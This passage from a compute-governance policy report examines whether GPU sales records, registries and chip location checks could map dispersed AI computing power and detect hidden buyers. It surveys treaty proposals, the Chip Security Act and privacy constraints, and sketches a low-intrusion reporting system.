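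The conclusion is based on an analysis of possible evasion methods, not a test on real cloud records. It also depends on the assumptions that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs and that these companies know who their customers are. The second assumption is weaker, because the method examines one customer at a time. A developer renting GPUs through twelve shell companies would look like twelve customers unless someone had linked the companies.

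Training methods that require less communication make scattered GPUs more useful, and could also make the data exchanged between them harder to notice. Seferis and Fist argue that a large training run would still exchange a noticeable amount of data at regular intervals. The experiments they cite used only four servers with eight GPUs each, and models of up to a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model ten times that size with GPUs on three continents.

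Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a model with almost no communication between them and combine them at the end. The method also covers only rented GPUs, so if the buyer of the 60 graphics cards runs them in an office, no cloud company can measure how many hours they run or the traffic between them.

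## Whether the records could be joined to map dispersed computing power

No company or agency has a complete list of GPU owners, but many have part of one.

| Record holder | Buyers it can name | Place | Serial numbers | How long it keeps records | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, such as Nvidia | Direct customers and the largest end users | Headquarters, sometimes the data centre | Usually, for its own products | Five years for US exports, otherwise tax rules | BIS for US exports, courts |
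| Board partner | Distributors, and owners who register or return cards | Warehouse or owner's address | Yes | Usually at least the warranty period | Courts, often in Taiwan |
| Distributor | Resellers, and end users it ships to directly | Delivery address | Sometimes | Tax rules | Tax authorities, courts, BIS for US exports |
| Computer builder or value-added reseller | The organisation and a contact person | Delivery address, or the actual site under an on-site repair contract | Usually the machine's, sometimes each GPU's | Length of the contract, then tax rules | Tax authorities, courts, BIS for US exports |
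| Shop | Online customers, few cash customers | Delivery address or branch | Sometimes | Tax rules | Tax authorities, courts |
| Online marketplace | Buyer's and seller's accounts | Delivery address | Rarely | Tax rules and company policy | Tax authorities for many sellers, courts for buyers |
| US government | Exporters and foreign recipients | Destination | No | Federal record rules | BIS, the Census Bureau and customs already have them |

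Tax rules generally require businesses to keep sales records for three years in the United States, six in Britain and, for invoices, eight in Germany. An American shop could therefore delete the record of a GPU sale while the GPU is still useful. Most of the powers in the last column apply only to a single tax audit, investigation or export, so they don't let anyone collect all the records to find out who owns GPUs.

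### Totals, bulk buyers or every card

A map of regional totals would be the easiest to make because it doesn't require buyers' names. IDC already collects weekly sales data from the largest North American distributors. An analyst with similar data could multiply the number of cards of each model by that model's computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which scores about 15,824 on total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the export rules.

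Suppose buyers in one country purchase 100,000 RTX 5090s and 300,000 RTX 5080s in a year. With TPPs of about 6,700 and 3,600, the cards add up to about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Most of them will only run games, so the total is an upper limit on what they could contribute to AI. It would also be wrong if many cards crossed a border after the sale. But such totals would still show whether dispersed computing power was growing quickly, and in which countries.

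A list of bulk buyers, meaning everyone who bought more than a certain amount, looks feasible if a law requires sellers to report them. The largest buyers usually have accounts, invoices and delivery appointments, and sellers want to know them. Nvidia's China team reportedly had contact details for ten large mining companies but could only estimate how many cards the smaller miners had bought.

Mapping every card would require an owner and an address for each of the 11 or 12 million cards that manufacturers ship each quarter, and again for each resale. Existing records are far too incomplete for this. When Ethereum mining ended, researchers couldn't say whether 10 million or 20 million cards had been used for mining, let alone who bought them afterwards. Completing the records would mean registering every owner, as governments do with cars.

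### Joining files from different sellers

Record linkage means working out which entries in different files describe the same person, company or object. This is easy when the files share a unique number. A tax or company registration number links purchases by the same buyer, and a serial number links the sale, repair and resale of the same card. EVGA used a serial number to recognise one of its stolen cards in Vietnam. The manufacturer's part number shows which model, and therefore how much computing power, changed hands.

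Many sales files identify GPUs only by part number, so an analyst would have to compare names and addresses to decide whether "Severn Animation Ltd" in one file is "Severn Animation Studios" in another. The usual method is to estimate how much more often two records agree when they belong to the same customer than when they don't.

As a hypothetical example, take two resellers that both serve the same 10,000 companies. If an analyst picks one record from each file at random, the odds that both belong to the same company are about 1 to 10,000. Suppose the postcodes agree for 95% of true matches and for one in 2,000 other pairs, and the names look similar for 90% of true matches and one in 500 other pairs. For a pair that agrees on both:

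odds of a match = (1 ÷ 10,000) × (0.95 ÷ 0.0005) × (0.90 ÷ 0.002) ≈ 86 to 1

That is a probability of about 99%. With the postcode alone, it would be 16%, because so many pairs of companies share a postcode by chance.

The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but they often aren't. Companies in the same group may share both a building and part of a name, so the software could merge an animation studio with its parent's property business. It could also fail to link two records of the same studio, for instance if the studio has moved.

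If the software links purchases made by different buyers, it can create a bulk buyer who doesn't exist. It can also hide a real one by failing to link purchases made by the same buyer. Missed links matter less for the biggest buyers. If a company buys six cards from each of ten shops and the software links only eight of the purchases, the company still appears with 48 cards. If it buys six from each of two shops and the software misses the link, it appears as two small buyers, neither of whom reaches a ten-card threshold.

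Duplicates are a bigger problem for the totals. When Asus sells a card to a distributor, which sells it to a shop, which sells it to a gamer, three companies record a sale, so adding up their files would count the card three times. An analyst should count only the last sale of each card, subtract returns, and count each eight-GPU server on an invoice as eight GPUs.

Analysts can check the shops' combined files against manufacturers' shipments. If board partners shipped 500,000 cards into a country and channel inventory grew by 50,000, about 450,000 cards must have reached buyers. If the files contain only 360,000, the analyst knows they cover about 80% of sales, even without knowing who bought the rest.

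### How quickly the map goes out of date

Suppose a share *c* of sales has a correct named holder at first, and a fraction *r* of the cards changes hands each year without a record. After *t* years, the share that is still correct is

*c* × (1 − *r*)ᵗ

If sellers correctly name 60% of the buyers and 10% of the cards change hands unrecorded each year, the records would correctly identify the owners of about 39% of the cards after four years (0.6 × 0.9⁴). Both rates are hypothetical, since nobody has measured either one for graphics cards.

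A list that gains new sales every year is more accurate overall than its oldest entries are. If buyers purchased the same number of cards in each of five years, about 49% of the entries would be correct when the oldest were four years old. If the speed of new cards also doubled every two years, the correct entries would account for about 53% of the total computing power, because newer cards are faster and their entries are more likely to be correct.

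Some owners are also easier to track than others. For companies with repair contracts, the starting share might be 90% and the annual loss 5%, which would leave 73% correct after four years. But if half the cards were resold in one of the four years, as might happen after another collapse in mining, the 39% would fall to about 22%.

The formula treats every card as equally likely to be sold, and it doesn't count cards that owners keep but move to another city. It also leaves out corrections, though a repair or warranty registration can supply the right name years after the sale. A list that sellers update from their repair files would therefore go out of date more slowly.

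### Finding a few hidden buyers

A map of computing power should include every large owner. An investigator may want to find only the few who are buying for smugglers or secretly assembling an illegal cluster, which is much harder.

Take another hypothetical example, a list of 20,000 bulk buyers of whom 20 matter to the investigator. A computer program flags suspicious purchases. It catches 80% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

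- 0.80 × 20 = 16 correct flags
- 0.05 × 19,980 = 999 false alarms

Fewer than 2% of the 1,015 flagged buyers matter. If each check took a day, investigators would need more than four working years to check them all.

A second test would help if it used different evidence. Suppose the program checks quantities, and investigators then compare each flagged buyer's repair requests with those of similar customers. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 13 of the 20 buyers who matter remain flagged, along with 50 false alarms. The share of flagged buyers who matter rises to about 20%, but the two tests together miss seven of the 20.

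The tests would be less independent if the same people had prepared all the evidence, as prosecutors allege happened at the warehouses of Company-1, a Super Micro customer.

### What the treaty and registry proposals would record

The most detailed plan for using old sales records comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Countries would have to put any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and submit a register of such clusters within 120 days. The register would list each cluster's location, chips, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and countries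 would update it at least every 90 days.

Governments would get several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders, and compare them with the register to find undeclared clusters. Foreign inspectors could check samples rather than every record. Scher and colleagues rate how useful this supply-chain tracking would be for clusters of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | For the country's own authorities | For foreign inspectors | Target for registering such clusters |
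|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Year 2 |
| 1 | Not rated as useful | Not rated as useful | Never |

The ratings are judgements, but they fit the evidence from actual sales. Records are best for buyers large enough to need invoices and repair contracts, and worst for people with only one or two cards. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most AI chips quickly but take longer to register most clusters, because a few huge data centres contain most of the chips.

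The threshold of 16 H100s is meant to spare hobbyists. Scher and colleagues point out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own so many. But 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards exceed the threshold in nominal computing power and cost about $76,000 at their launch price, not counting the computers they run in. They would be slower than the H100s for training large models, but the treaty would cover them if they were in one place.

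The treaty also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which can be stricter than its limit on computing power. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation cards, which a visual-effects studio could own, have 96 gigabytes each, or 1,344 in total, but only about seven H100-equivalents of computing power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends a memory limit of the same size but would count only high-bandwidth memory, the kind in data-centre chips. That would exempt the studio, because its cards use ordinary graphics memory.

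Chips below the line could stay where they are. Countries would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and notice when somebody combines enough chips to cross the line. The one-H100 threshold could refer to the total in one purchase, which would include three RTX 5090s, or to the power of a single chip, in which case no current gaming card would qualify and a buyer could collect hundreds unnoticed. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of all these smaller sales but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose H100-class chips to remain once governments have catalogued the large clusters.

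Other proposals would record new chips from the factory onwards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips, then adding chain-of-custody records and random audits, and only then adding security features to the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares such a registry to the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material. It rates a registry as feasible in the near term and the analysis of trade data as possible now.

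A registry is easiest to start at the factory, because so few factories make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each new AI chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a controlled facility, and normally prohibiting transfers outside that system. This could work for H100s, but gaming cards go to people's homes rather than controlled facilities, so the chain of custody would end on delivery.

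*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests reducing the problem by restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies, which keep better records. But a small company that wanted to keep medical or legal data on its own premises would lose that choice, and a rule for AI chips would not stop sales of gaming cards.

Rahman examines whether these measures would catch a developer who splits an illegal training run among many small sites. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups and moderately effective against states. He rates its burden on everyone else as low. Splitting the work wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips, which makes it harder to avoid a registry that covers most chips.

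The rating assumes that governments have already built a registry. Chips sold before it started would stay unregistered until they wore out or became obsolete. Developers can now combine different kinds of hardware in one training run, so a company could register its new chips and quietly use old ones alongside them.

Rahman also recommends financial and procurement audits, which he compares to the way banks detect structuring. He estimates that secretly training a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at small sites would take about $441 million of hardware, and he considers purchases on that scale easy to detect in a market economy. That seems right if one company makes all the purchases. But if several buyers split them into $500,000 orders, there would be 882 sales, and someone would have to link the buyers before the total looked unusual.

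### Tracking each chip instead

Location checks avoid some of these problems by testing the chip directly. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers can narrow down the area.

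A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the method is hard to fool as long as the secret key stays in the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, notes that the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high, above that of any paperwork check, though it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

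*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It concludes that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but significant cost. It also concludes that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommends following up the leads with physical inspections.

Location checks don't replace sales records, because knowing that a chip is in Malaysia helps only if somebody knows where it should be. CSET therefore recommends making one organisation responsible for each chip's intended location, even after several resales. That organisation would need much the same information as a registry. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with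 ties to China. An ownership record might distinguish these cases when the location can't.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of these checks in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and it would cover chips and computers in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Most gaming cards are outside those classes.

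The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Either a location check or periodic on-site audits would meet the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move the evidence first. The quoted requirement also doesn't apply to sales inside the United States, such as the alleged sales to Janford Realtor.

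The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

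At the start of December, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott had just signalled support for a group of chip bills that members of his Senate Banking Committee wanted to include, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Who may see the records

European data-protection law makes it hard for shops to pool their customer files. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts new uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. Customers gave their addresses to receive parcels, not to help someone map computing power. Parliament could require shops to report the data, but the requirement would have to be necessary and proportionate.

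Joining sales records is easier to justify under the GDPR for companies than for gamers. The GDPR doesn't protect information about a company as such, though it does protect information about an employee named on the order or a sole trader working from home. A register that lists a company's number, site and GPU models, but no contact person, would contain much less personal data than a shop's ordinary invoice file.

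The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Constitution limits how officials can get business records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the request before complying. A law that let officials search any computer shop's customer file whenever they liked could face the same objection.

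Sellers have their own reasons for secrecy. Rivals can use a reseller's customer list to decide whom to approach, and sharing prices could help sellers keep them high. A neutral body could collect the data and return only totals, as IDC does for distributors, and it would not need prices.

Replacing customers' names with codes protects them less than it seems to. If every seller uses the same public formula to turn a customer's registration number into a code, anyone who has the codes can run every possible number through the formula and look for matches. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. To prevent this, the sellers would need a secret key or a method such as private set intersection. Neither would match misspelled names as well as a person could, so both work best when all the sellers record the same official number for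 each customer.

Borders also limit access to sales records, as they do for export investigators. For a national map, distributors and shops inside the country are a better source than a board partner in Taiwan, because local authorities can require them to provide records. These sellers' records won't include cards that residents buy from foreign websites. A group of companies may also have a different registration number in each country.

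Software could reduce the cost. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform where exporters would upload documents for language models to compare, and a similar system could reject sales reports that lack a part number. But the cost depends more on the number of reports. At GAO's average of $3.40 for a bank's cash report, 20,000 reports on bulk buyers would cost sellers $68,000. At $81, the highest estimate from any institution, they would cost $1.6 million. Manufacturers ship roughly 47 million graphics cards a year, and a report for each would cost about $160 million at the lower price, though automated filing should be cheaper.

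### Whether to include ordinary buyers

The best argument for recording small purchases is that a large purchase can be disguised as many small ones. Small owners could also matter collectively if training methods that need little communication between machines ever made a volunteer network like Folding@home useful for AI. An exemption for gaming cards would leave the volunteers' hardware out of the ownership records.

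But the names of people with one card each would be of little use for measuring such a network. Its computing power depends on how many of them join, which can't be learned from sales records, and the number of suitable cards is already available from regional totals. Small owners' entries would probably also go out of date fastest, because gamers resell their cards and seldom have repair contracts.

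A database of every sale would record all the innocent customers, but a determined buyer could get around it by recruiting other people to buy for them, as methamphetamine producers did. A leak would give burglars a list of homes with expensive hardware, and a future government could use the data for another purpose. American law forbids a central register of gun owners because of similar fears, yet police can still trace most guns. Collecting more data also doesn't guarantee that investigators will use it, since they open few of the cash reports that banks file.

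On balance, the case against naming ordinary buyers is stronger. Governments could limit a registry to certain chips or to purchases above a certain volume, which would affect fewer private individuals. Volume is the better limit for mapping dispersed computing power, because a limit by chip type would miss a company with 500 gaming cards.

### A reporting system with few names

In the least intrusive system that these cases support, distributors and shops would send a statistics office monthly counts of each GPU model sold in each region, without buyers' names. The office would merge any count covering fewer than ten buyers with the counts for neighbouring regions, so that nobody could work out who had bought the only eight-GPU server in a small town.

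Sellers would also report customers who bought more than two H100-equivalents from them within a year, if they already had the customer's details from an account, invoice or delivery. Five RTX 5090s would exceed that threshold. The report would list the site, the models and quantities, and the customer's official company number if there was one. Sellers would not have to accuse the buyer of anything. European shops already ask businesses for similar details when selling restricted explosives ingredients.

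The office would add up the reports for each buyer and list only buyers whose total exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. It would delete the other reports after a year. An architecture practice with twelve RTX 5000 Ada workstation cards has about three H100-equivalents, so its reseller would report the sale, but the office would not list the practice.

Once a year, the office would ask listed owners whether they still had the GPUs and where they kept them. Sellers would keep the serial numbers and look up a single card when customs or a court had a specific reason to ask, much as gun dealers do when a gun is traced.

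Honest companies would have little reason to avoid this system, and most are easy to find. A buyer who wanted to stay hidden could buy four RTX 5090s from each of ten shops and own 40 without any shop having to report. Front companies could each stay below 16 H100-equivalents. A listed owner could give a false address, and a workshop could move the chips to new boards whose serial numbers no seller recognised. Rahman recommends rewarding whistleblowers, since people have to buy, install and maintain hardware at every hidden site, but this works less well for an operation that two friends could run.

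The system would also start with no record of the cards people already own. Sellers could make a one-time submission of older invoices, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would require, but some sellers have deleted theirs, and other invoices no longer name the current owner because the cards have been resold. Somebody who bought 71 second-hand RTX 5080s for cash would have more than 16 H100-equivalents and would not appear on the list.
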